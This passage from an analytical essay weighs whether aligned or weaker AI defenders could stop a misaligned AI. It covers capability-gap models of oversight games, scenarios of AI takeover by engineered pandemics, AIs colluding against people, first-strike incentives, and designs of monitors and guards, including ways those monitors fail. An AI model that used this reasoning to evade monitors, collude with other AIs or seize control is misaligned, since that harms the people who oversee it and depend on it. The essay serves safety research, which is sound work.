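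In this model, a player needs a minimum of general ability to play a game at all. Above that minimum, skill rises in a straight line with ability until the player has mastered the game, after which more ability doesn't help. In a contest as simple as tic-tac-toe, a defender that has mastered the game can therefore be far behind in general ability without being at a disadvantage.

In the four games, the value of extra ability differed greatly between the two sides:

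| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains from more general ability | Guard's estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard; hardly the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The Houdini, much more than the Guard | 10.0% |
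| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI contained | The Guard; hardly the Houdini | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so the result for debate is less encouraging than it looks. In Backdoor Code, the Guards did well against weak Houdinis, but their advantage shrank as both sides became more capable, so a defender in such a contest would be better off fighting early. Stronger Houdinis produced more programs that worked as intended, but those programs were no harder to detect.

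The percentages already include help from a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. The chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In one example, both sides gain equally from general ability, the overall gap in general ability is 500 points, and the final Houdini is rated 300 points above the first Guard at the game. A single step succeeds about 15 percent of the time. With two steps, Houdini's lead at each falls to 50 points, each step succeeds about 43 percent of the time, and the chain succeeds about 18 percent of the time. A third step would lower the total to 16 percent. Chains help much more when the game already favors the Guard. They also take time, since somebody has to train and check each new model, and a fast takeoff might not allow that.

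Engels and colleagues tested prompted role-play rather than AIs with goals of their own, and a language model judged who won the wargames. Their results are stronger evidence that the effect of a capability gap varies by task than they are for any particular percentage. They also studied supervision, in which the Guard knows which system to watch, whereas a defender facing an escaped AI would first have to find it.

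If a single loss is permanent, the defender's chance of staying in control shrinks with each encounter. If the defender wins each encounter with a probability of 90 percent, that chance falls below half after seven encounters. At 99 percent, it falls below half after 69. A weaker defender would have to make serious encounters rare or ensure that it could recover from a loss.

The lag formula and the Elo formula can be joined with one assumption, which nobody has tested for real conflicts, that each doubling of capability is worth a fixed number of rating points. The defender's odds of winning are then

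odds = h / r^b

where *r* is the capability ratio, *h* is the defender's odds if the two sides were equally capable, and *b* is how strongly the contest rewards capability. With *h* = 1 and *b* = 1, a defender facing a ratio of 3.5 wins 22 percent of the time, and one facing a ratio of 90 wins 1 percent of the time. If the contest rewards capability only half as strongly (*b* = 0.5), the chances are 35 and 10 percent.

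A defender with a good position does better. Suppose it would win ten times for every loss against an equally capable opponent, and *b* is 1 again. It has a 74 percent chance of winning at a ratio of 3.5, despite being much less capable, but only a 10 percent chance at a ratio of 90. A fixed advantage can make up for a fixed lag while progress is slow, but rapid self-improvement can overwhelm that advantage within months.

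### AI 2027's ending and the second-strongest AI

The most detailed dispute about a weaker defender concerns the darker of AI 2027's two endings, in which the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. They agree to build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will keep the peace. Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way. It kills almost everyone with engineered diseases and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

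Buterin objects that everyone else's defenses would improve too. He draws on the scenario's own predictions, which include cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then.

He gives rough numbers for airborne disease. Better ventilation, filtering and ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Monitoring the air for unknown genetic sequences would make it harder for a disease to spread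 unnoticed. The figures are guesses, and an attacker could design a pathogen to get around some of these measures. But filters and lamps keep working however intelligent the attacker is, so using them does not depend on outthinking it.

Buterin expects that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Suppose an AI has 90 percent of what it wants, would get the rest by winning, and would lose everything by failing. An attack is worthwhile only if it has more than a 90 percent chance of success. Consensus-1, which already controls most of the world's industry, is in roughly that position. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down tomorrow has almost nothing to lose, and might attack with a 5 percent chance of success. Even an AI with much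 to lose might wait to attack until its lead made failure unlikely.

A more basic answer to Buterin is that the second-strongest AI in this ending of AI 2027 protects no one, because it is also misaligned and makes a deal with the strongest. A weaker AI can help only if someone has aligned at least one system near the frontier, and in the story nobody does so in time. Buterin's argument therefore shows how a weaker aligned AI could be useful, but not that one would exist.

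Buterin names three conditions for his defenses to work. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack and disable everyone's defenses at once. And it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. In the scenario, Consensus-1 has the trust of both governments, so the first and third conditions have probably failed before the attack begins. For the third, Buterin proposes that people use AI assistants that run on their own devices, are loyal only to them, and point out manipulation. He suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key company staff, who would be easier to reach in time than the whole population. Their assistants would be "slightly less" capable than the superhuman AI trying to persuade them.

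Much depends on how far behind "slightly" is. Buterin himself writes that defense becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up. With a three-month lag, the analyst's horizon would be more than half the persuader's if horizons double every 3.6 months, but only an eighth if they double every month. His case against AI 2027 is strong if takeoff lasts years, but weak if a takeoff inside a data center finishes before factories have received orders for the filters.

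### What a weaker defender can rely on

The most obvious way for a weaker defender to compensate is with more computing power, which lets it run more copies. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A defender with the American share would have about seven times as much as an attacker with the Chinese share. But extra copies, like extra human analysts, help mainly with work that divides easily, such as inspecting millions of computers. A defender also couldn't quickly build much more computing capacity, because the amount added each quarter takes about nine months to double. If the misaligned AI is already running in the largest data centers, the attacker has the advantage in computing power.

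A defender with legal standing can buy chips openly, ask companies to install its updates and get a court to order a data center shut down. An AI in hiding has to do everything through theft, deception or human accomplices, and any of these could expose it. But the defender has this advantage only once people know which AI is misaligned. Until then, both systems may have contracts, government customers and a good reputation.

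A head start helps most where defenses take a long time to build but little intelligence to run. A city that already has clean indoor air and stocks of protective equipment has removed one of the attacker's easiest options, even if its AI is a year behind the attacker's. Power grid control software is harder to protect in advance, because an AI with new methods may find flaws that an older one missed.

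Buterin thinks this problem is solvable for the most important programs. If developers also have bug-finding AIs, they can search their code before releasing it, and for small critical programs they can prove mathematically that whole classes of flaws are absent. A correct proof holds however capable the attacker is, so the lag doesn't matter for whatever the proof covers. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in what people asked the program to do, or tricks played on the people who operate it. A large amount of ordinary software also won't have this protection, because nobody will pay to verify it.

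A defender that finds a flaw first can also still be attacked through it if the repair arrives late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It was six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity, and the developers had already found and repaired the flaws. A defender's effective lag therefore includes the days or weeks its repairs take to reach users' machines.

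## Whether an aligned AI of equal power would win

In the formula *odds = h / r^b*, *h* is the defender's odds against an equally capable opponent. It depends on everything except capability, including each side's resources, how hard it is to attack compared with defending, and the rules each side obeys. If these factors cancel out, *h* is 1 and equal power gives the defender an even chance. Optimists expect humanity to have better odds than that because it starts with most of the world's resources.

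### Copying the other side's strategy

The best-known argument for this view is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), which is named after a proof in game theory. In tic-tac-toe, an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could therefore make any opening move and then use the same strategy, since it is equally available to both. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

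Christiano's assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money, computing power and knowledge. He needed the assumption for an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, which works like this:

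1. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 10 percent of the world's resources, and people with aligned AIs control the other 90 percent.
2. Divide the people into nine groups, each with the same resources as the misaligned AI.
3. By the assumption, each group can gain influence as effectively as the misaligned AI does.
4. Ten players with equal resources and equally good strategies can expect equal shares, so people keep 90 percent of the influence.

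People do well here because they begin with 90 percent. If they began with half, they could expect to keep half. The result is also an average. The ten players might each keep a tenth, or they might fight until one has everything, in which case people would have a 10 percent chance of losing it all. Nobody in this argument defeats the misaligned AI, which can expect to keep its tenth.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. In the comments on his post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them into three groups.

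Some goals are easier to pursue than others. An AI that wants as many computers as possible can measure its progress by counting them, and so can anyone who trains another AI to help it. People who want a good future have no such simple test, so they find it harder to train AIs for that goal, run institutions that serve it, and agree among themselves.

Taylor's argument also assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss, but either side could destroy much of what they are competing for. An AI that cares little about the damage could threaten extinction and demand concessions. Making the same threat would not help people who would lose too much by carrying it out. A small group also has less reason than a large one to contribute to shared safety, though it benefits just as much when others contribute.

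Finally, people want more than influence. They also want to stay alive and in touch with the world without being manipulated into madness. People are harder to protect than an AI, which can keep copies of itself in a bunker, because they need air, food and company. Even if their AI survived a war with its resources intact, the people who could tell it how to use them might be dead or mad.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about alignment for many years, raised a more basic problem in the same discussion. Many alignment plans aim for a corrigible AI, one that lets the people in charge correct it or shut it down. Dai argued that such an AI would respect its users' wishes even when they were strategic mistakes, and that people cannot copy a strategy they are unable to understand. He compared their situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the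 program is building a better position, but the only thing the player can do about it is let another program choose every move.

Christiano replied that the aligned AI would look for strategies the same way the misaligned AI does, rather than by watching and imitating it. It would use everything a misaligned AI could learn about gaining influence. The user would give it a broad instruction, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want." The AI could then gain a strong position and later ask the user how to use it.

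That is a good answer to the worry about copying, but users would have to trust plans that they could check only with the help of other AIs and might never understand. If they insisted on understanding every step, their AI could use only strategies simple enough for people to follow, and Dai's problem would return.

Dai also thought of strategies that decent people would refuse to copy. A misaligned AI might do its work by running programs that suffer, perhaps specifically to outcompete humane rivals. Christiano was unsure whether this was possible, but he agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage because they only have to destroy. He still considered the assumption mostly true.

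### The handicaps of an aligned defender

Christiano considered alignment itself the most obvious place the assumption could fail. Because of the alignment tax, people with aligned AIs might achieve slightly less than a misaligned AI with the same resources. How much this matters depends on whether the tax applies once or continuously.

If alignment used up a tenth of people's resources just once, it would do little harm, because their share would only fall from 90 percent to 89 percent. But suppose the misaligned AI doubles its resources every year, and alignment continually slows people's growth by a tenth, to 0.9 doublings a year. People start with nine times as much, a lead of about 3.2 doublings, and lose a tenth of a doubling each year, so the misaligned AI catches up after about 32 years. If it doubles its resources every month, and people's growth is still a tenth slower, it catches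 up after about 32 months. Even a small continuous slowdown is therefore dangerous when growth is fast, unless people can remove the misaligned AI or end the slowdown before it catches up.

The law also puts an aligned AI at a disadvantage. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), an EA Forum post, points out that an AI that does what its owners intend has owners whom a court can punish. A misaligned AI can copy itself onto any server it hacks and hire people with stolen money. The defender may not be allowed to enter those servers to remove it without the owner's consent or something like police powers, which usually end at a national border.

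The post considers five legal forms for a defender AI: a private security company, a police force, an army, a security service, and a sovereign that answers to no other authority. Each has different powers, and a government could pass laws that give defender AIs more freedom. But those laws might themselves endanger the public, and legislators might not pass them until they understood the threat. It could be worse for a defender AI to break the law. The more powerful the AI, the more its lawbreaking would frighten people, and the post describes a backlash so large that the AI would have to take over the world to continue.

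A misaligned AI might also take over legally, by earning money, buying companies and persuading voters, which would leave the police no grounds to stop it. The aligned AI's legal standing could outweigh these handicaps in a contest that lasts for years, but it would help much less in one that ends before courts can act.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, made the broadest case against relying on a good AI to stop a bad one. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Byrnes argued that powerful good AGIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios, for four reasons:

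- Destruction may be cheaper than protection.
- People may not trust a good AGI with the powers it needs.
- The defender may lack the necessary resources.
- Some attacks may be impossible to stop once the bad AGI exists, so somebody has to prevent it from being built.

An aligned AI can be as intelligent as a misaligned one and still lose, because it has to stop every catastrophic attack while the attacker needs only one to succeed. For example, a misaligned AI that doesn't need people could try to start a nuclear war, and it would succeed if a single deception led to an exchange of missiles. The defender could not make up for this by destroying something of the attacker's, because it would have failed if the people it serves were dead.

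An aligned AI can be hindered by people's distrust even if it deserves their trust. If it sees an attack coming, it might ask for control of the power grid. A misaligned AI of equal ability could make the same request with equally convincing evidence. If the grid's owners cannot tell the two apart, they would be sensible to refuse both, and the aligned AI would have to fight without the grid. In this case, better ways of verifying an AI's goals would help the defender more than extra intelligence would.

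Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considered three drastic remedies. One is to forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI. Another is to build friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, so they can defend people without waiting for permission. The third is to build a huge defense system against all AGIs after one has caused a catastrophe.

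Byrnes thought it unlikely that anyone would carry out these remedies. A safe and sufficiently powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use one aggressively, and mistakes in carrying out the remedies could be disastrous. Under the second remedy, the AI no longer needs permission and can act in time, but its owners can't correct it if they have made a small error in its goals. The third works only if enough people and industry survive the catastrophe to build the system.

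The strength of Byrnes's case depends on timing. According to Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who reaches similar conclusions through a different argument, Byrnes focuses on all-out attacks in the near term, before society has secured its networks. Defenders with several years and most of the world's resources could remove some of the easiest targets. Whether that would be enough depends on how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides become stronger.

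### When both sides become stronger

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together. Their model of computer security concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defenders find and repair *D*. The chance that the defenders have missed any particular flaw is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the attacker can expect to have

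zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

If the system has 100 flaws and the two sides are equally good at finding them, the result is as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, yet the attacker does well in the middle rows and gets nothing by the last. At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more openings. With enough effort, the defenders repair nearly every flaw, including most of those the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better flaw-finding software as an increase in both sides' effort. By that reasoning, a contest between two equally matched AIs might favor the attacker while they are moderately capable and the defender once they are extremely capable.

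However, the defenders have to be very thorough. If a single zero-day is enough to cause a disaster, finding 90 percent of the flaws still leaves nine chances for disaster. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers keep writing code, so defenders must find flaws faster than developers introduce them.

The model may understate the defenders' strength because it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Similar AIs may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps the defenders. They would benefit most against a misaligned copy of their own AI. A rival that had invented a new way to search for flaws would be more dangerous than the copy, even if it found no more of them.

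The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. An attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border and needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through there. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point. The defender spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. If each side has three units, 1.2 get through. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point and nobody gets through, because the border has a fixed length and a large enough army can cover it.

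Pathogens are harder to defend against than software flaws. Developers can send a repair to every copy of a program at almost no cost, but a vaccine takes much longer to distribute, and people have to agree to take it. There are also far too many possible viruses for defenders to check them all, as they could with the flaws in a program. If both sides become twice as good at designing molecules, the attacker has twice as many weapons to choose from, while the defender still has to wait for factories and clinics. Some measures, such as the air filters Buterin recommends, work against many pathogens at once, so defenders don't have to predict which of them an attacker will use.

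*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology as strongly favorable to attackers at present and computer security as moderately so, though it calls these ratings speculative. It also describes how AI could help defenders in biology, such as by detecting outbreaks quickly or designing vaccines that spread from person to person. Such vaccines would solve the problem of distribution, but they would infect people who had not consented, so a law-abiding AI might not be able to use them.

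The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes growing evidence that malicious actors and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. To know whether attackers or defenders gain more, one would also have to measure how much AI helps the people who repair software and develop vaccines.

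Success in one domain may not make up for failure in another. The EA Forum post calls this the "single domain theorem," under which the whole defense fails if an attacker wins in any one domain that is sufficient for takeover. Extra layers of defense help within a single domain. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of attacks, fewer than 1 percent get past all three. But the defender has to hold every domain. If an attacker can choose among six, and the defense in each has a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only 74 percent. An attacker that knows which domain is weakest will attack there first. Equal overall power is therefore not enough for a defender that is strong in computer security but weak in biology.

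*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that history suggests such worries are exaggerated, based partly on a graph of deaths in conflict that has no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it much easier to destroy a city than to protect one, but they have killed few people since 1945 because governments were afraid to use them. A misaligned AI with no cities to lose would have less reason for restraint.

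### The advantage of striking first

Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that equally powerful AIs could lead to disaster even if all of them obeyed their owners. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because obedience is easier to achieve than good values and because the people in charge like power. If nobody prevents others from building AGI, more and more people will own one that can improve itself. Eventually, somebody will order theirs to hide and build factories that can copy themselves. The AI can then use the factories to become more intelligent and develop weapons until it can take over.

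Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Everyone would prefer peace to a general war, but each does better by attacking than by waiting, and the losers get no later chance to retaliate. The most ruthless owner is likely to attack first, since decent people will hesitate to risk mass destruction.

The incentive can be put in numbers. Suppose two owners each value victory at 1, defeat at 0 and lasting peace at 0.9. Whoever attacks first wins with probability *w*. An owner who thinks the other will attack with probability *q* should compare

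value of attacking = w

value of waiting = q × (1 − w) + (1 − q) × 0.9

If *w* is 80 percent, attacking is better once *q* exceeds 14 percent, even though both owners would prefer peace. If *w* is 60 percent, attacking is better only once *q* exceeds 60 percent. A modest reduction in the advantage of striking first can therefore make peace much more stable.

Several commenters thought Herd had overestimated that advantage. One argued that more players strengthen deterrence, since an aggressor would have to defeat a natural coalition of everyone else. In the formula, more players lower *w* but also raise *q*. If an owner has ten rivals and each has a 5 percent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent. Herd conceded that nuclear deterrence might grow stronger with more participants, but noted that the world has tried it with only nine nuclear states, and that AGI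 might allow one side to win without being destroyed in return.

Another commenter objected that defenders can grow exponentially too. A hidden project might start with a millionth of the rest of the world's resources and double them every four weeks. It would overtake the rest of the world in about 20 months if the world's resources doubled once a year, but it would never catch up if they also doubled every four weeks. Herd answered that decent people would be reluctant to turn the Earth or the Moon into an arms factory, and that the worst actors would be the first to grow at full speed. In that case, the defender would be weaker because of its owners' scruples, as in Christiano's and Byrnes's arguments.

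The project also has to stay hidden. A third commenter doubted that early AGI could improve itself in secret, because it would need either a large cluster of commercial chips or extremely precise manufacturing of its own. Herd accepted that this would delay the danger until robots were about as capable as people, which he expected within ten years. Until then, governments that track chips and factories have a good chance of noticing such a project.

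Others hoped that if war would obviously end badly and cooperation would leave most owners better off, the owners' superhuman AIs would recognize this and advise them to cooperate. Herd was not sure that a cooperative solution exists. He thought an agreement to share the enormous wealth from AI might satisfy a few owners, but not the "teenagers and other malcontents" who would have AGI later if it kept spreading.

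A larger advantage for attackers does not always leave both sides worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they pay for large armies and any war is also large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short, with relatively small losses. Herd's scenario resembles this last case, but the losses from a short war are small only if the loser survives.

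Another objection is that Herd's position is inconsistent. He expects early owners to find it too difficult or dangerous to stop everyone else from building AGI. But if the first to attack can win and keep control, the same abilities would let a well-meaning owner stop the others. Herd agreed that the abilities are the same, but feared that well-meaning owners would delay using them because the operation could be bloody, and that a worse owner would act first.

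After the discussion, Herd concluded that the world could survive a few superintelligences controlled by different governments, but not indefinitely. He hoped that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI would see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, and use their AI to enforce it with as little force as possible.

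## Defense by many aligned systems

Some researchers would rather rely on a large population of AIs than on one guardian or a few armed rivals. The AIs would limit one another, much as auditors, courts and police forces limit people and companies. A misaligned AI would face the combined ability of all the others, so no single defender would have to match it.

### Police, laboratories and specialists

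Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the simplest version of this argument in a January 2024 interview with TIME's Billy Perrigo. Asked what would happen if somebody programmed an AI to dominate, LeCun said "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He expected smarter, good AIs to take down the bad ones, as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which would not exist in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that police in most of the United States have a legal monopoly on force even though many people own extremely powerful weapons.

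Unlike a gun, however, an AI can copy itself. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, points out in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that nobody can keep bad actors from using an open-weight model. They can delete the code containing its safety conditions or retrain the model to remove its safety training. LeCun's police AIs would therefore need a lasting lead, and they would have none over a misaligned AI inside the company that makes the best model. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reports that LeCun still argued in a 2026 keynote at the United Nations that fears about AI are overblown.

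LeCun suggested another defense in a Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in full in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. If somebody built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. He argued that the narrow AI would win if both had equal computing power, because the general one would have to spend some resources on taking over the world. LeCun labeled the post as not really serious, but the idea is worth answering, since a $30 chess toy does beat most people at chess. The toy wins because its opponents have to play chess. A general AI could instead cut the narrow AI's electricity supply or persuade its owners to switch it off, and an AI that could counter every such move would no longer be narrow.

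In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, whose only mission would be to defend humanity against "rogue" AIs, which pursue dangerous goals whether or not anyone intended them to. Governments would provide most of the money, but the rules would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance. An international organization would coordinate them and set safety standards. Bengio presented the network as a "Plan B" in case regulation failed, and he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build an AI guaranteed to be safe.

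The laboratories would share discoveries with one another and keep them from everyone else. Secrecy would stop a rogue AI from reading about the defenses and planning around them. It might also keep the defenders ahead, since Bengio expected most rogue AIs to come from published research. If one of the laboratories produced a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs at least as capable.

Having more laboratories also means more chances to make a rogue AI. If each of five laboratories has an independent 10 percent chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent, but the chance that most of them do is below 1 percent. The network is safer than a single laboratory if four good AIs can reliably stop a rogue one, but more dangerous if a single rogue AI can release a pathogen that nobody can contain. The rogue AI would also know every secret that the laboratories had shared.

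Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that the most capable AI has to be a single agent with goals of its own. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects superintelligent abilities to arrive as a growing collection of services, with different systems for designing, testing and monitoring. He distinguishes a "supercapability", which is enormous by present standards, from a "superpower", which far exceeds what everyone else can do combined. A new superintelligence would have supercapabilities, but it would have no superpowers in a world that already had similar tools and had used them to prepare. The preparation has four parts:

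1. AI systems play attackers and defenders in simulated conflicts. The simulated physics favors the attackers, while the defenders get far more resources.
2. People build the defenses that win these contests by a wide margin, before they need them.
3. Surveillance sets a reliable upper limit on the physical capabilities of anyone who might be a threat.
4. Security systems use ample resources to block whatever threats remain.

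A misaligned superintelligence could then exist and make plans, but it could not acquire the factories or weapons to carry them out. Equally good planners would have tested the defenses, which answers the claim that prepared defenses must fail against a better planner. This approach requires a period in which the defenders have superintelligent services and no dangerous opponent. It also requires governments to accept the surveillance, and Drexler deliberately set such political questions aside.

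In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann start from existing institutions. They regard civilization as a superintelligence made of people, organizations and machines, which serves many different ends because nobody can dominate it. They would release advanced AIs to many parties at once and let the AIs join this system. They argue that if people can control the first powerful AI well enough to give it the right goal, they can also keep it from taking over, without first settling what humanity values.

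Proponents of this defense point out that civilization has already survived other superintelligences, namely large institutions such as companies and states. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies and states consist of people, who need sleep and can leak plans or refuse orders.

In this scheme, secure computers are the main protection against a rogue AI. Under "capability-based" security, a program receives only the permissions it needs for its task, so an attacker who hijacks a program that edits one file can access only that file. Peterson and colleagues note that researchers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. But the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations. They suggest growing secure systems inside the existing ones until the new systems can replace the old, as building codes require owners to reinforce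 old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They don't expect an emergency to speed this up, because organizations that have just suffered a major attack tend to spend more on familiar methods, even ones that cannot work.

For physical weapons, Peterson and colleagues describe an "active shield", a network of automatic monitors that watch for attacks and for faults in one another. The monitors would reveal information to people only when it met criteria that everyone had agreed on beforehand. All countries would have to switch the system on at the same time. A country that finished early might attack first, and fear of that would give the others a reason to attack first too. Peterson and colleagues wrote that they saw "no simple answer" to this danger, which Herd also saw among owners of obedient AIs.

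They also want the shield's design to be public, because countries would not trust it otherwise, whereas Bengio wants defensive methods to be kept secret. Each policy suits different defenses. A mathematical proof of security or an air filter works even if the attacker knows how it works, but a method for spotting suspicious behavior may stop working once the attacker knows which behavior it flags.

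### Whether the defenders must be aligned

Bengio's network and LeCun's police both need aligned AIs, but Drexler thinks a well-designed group of AIs can do without aligned members. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that aligning a superintelligent AI is neither necessary for safety nor sufficient, since somebody else could still build a dangerous one.

His alternative is to divide each large task. To protect a power grid, for example, several AIs would compete to propose plans while others competed to find flaws in them. People would choose a plan with the help of AI advisers. Specialized agents would carry it out in small steps, and other systems would monitor the results and report to people. If one of the planners hid a back door in its proposal, a critic would score well by exposing it. Training would have to make the critic good at finding flaws, but would not have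 to make it care about people.

If this works, an "aligned AI of comparable power" could be an arrangement of AIs that nobody trusts individually. When a planner AI and a critic AI disagree, people still have to decide which is right, and they may not understand the dispute. In the debate game that Engels and colleagues studied, judges did barely better than chance when the debaters were much more capable than they were.

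Bengio has proposed a guard that would have no goals. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop this system, which he calls Scientist AI. Scientist AI would form theories to explain its observations, weigh them against the evidence, and answer questions with probabilities. To guard an AI agent, it would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block any action whose estimated risk was above a fixed limit. A system without goals has no reason to lie to its operators or bargain with the agent. But it would have to understand the agent's plans well enough to foresee the harm, so it might still need to be about as capable as the agent.

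The limit is hard to set because many low-risk actions can together carry a high risk. Suppose the guard allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that took a million independent actions just below that limit would have about a 63 percent chance of causing one. The guard would therefore have to evaluate whole plans, or lower its limit as the number of actions grew.

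Scientist AI could also block only agents whose operators had installed it as a guard. If a misaligned AI escaped to other computers, Scientist AI might work out where it was and what it intended, but people or other AIs would have to stop it. Anyone who stole Scientist AI could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve their goal and carrying out the answer, so its owners would have to protect it carefully.

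### When the AIs make a deal

AIs that are supposed to check one another might cooperate against people instead. Yudkowsky argues that if 20 entities much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, it is presumptuous to think that people can make them betray one another. Each could model how the others reason and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People could not join such an agreement, because they would not understand the AIs well enough to know which promises to believe. If people did understand the AIs that well, he argues, they could negotiate with a single AI and would not need the other 19.

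Misaligned AIs with different goals can still prefer a deal with each other, which weakens the reply that they are natural enemies because they want the same resources for different purposes. Two AIs that each want the whole world would both rather toss a coin for it than let people switch them off. Only AIs with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from an agreement, and nobody knows how to give AIs such precise goals. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal of this kind.

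Drexler answers that collusion depends on circumstances, which designers can choose:

| Feature of the group | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |
| Participation needed | Part of the group is enough | One informer can ruin the plan |
| Backgrounds and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Restricted |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Made once and hard to observe |
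| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Adding members can make a plot much harder to keep secret. If each member has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing it, a plot with 5 members stays secret 59 percent of the time, one with 20 members 12 percent of the time, and one with 50 members 0.5 percent of the time. More members also reduce the reward needed to win over an informer. Suppose a plot has a 50 percent chance of success and the plotters would share the gains equally. Each member's expected share falls from 25 percent of the total with two plotters to 2.5 percent with 20, so people would need to offer an informer in the larger plot only slightly more than 2.5 percent. The AI would have to believe the offer, however, and it might trust people less than another AI whose reasoning it could examine.

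These figures apply only if the plot can't succeed unless every AI joins. A critic of Drexler's proposal noted that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies for a coup. If any 3 of 50 AIs could take over without the others' help, adding more AIs would mainly give plotters a wider choice of partners.

Copies of the same AI are a special case, because they may all reach the same decision without communicating. Drexler would count them as a single source of advice and deny them access to a shared clock, so they could not time a joint action. Inspectors could also restart a copy from a saved state and test it in many situations, with no memory of the earlier tests.

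Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail do not refute him. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks collusion is inevitable, but builders would still have to find an arrangement that works and keep it working. Restricting communication is difficult in practice. For example, agents that were supposed to be isolated cooperated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Restricting memory also weakens monitoring, because a monitor that cannot remember last week cannot notice an attack that consists of one harmless-looking step a day.

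Drexler's case is strongest for AIs that answer questions inside a designed system. It gives less support to LeCun's police AIs or to the AIs that Peterson and colleagues would release into society, because both kinds would meet on the open internet and could talk to anyone. Free communication might also help people if some of the AIs were at least partly aligned, since those AIs could identify one another and form a coalition with humanity against the rest.

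### Rivals and rulers that need people

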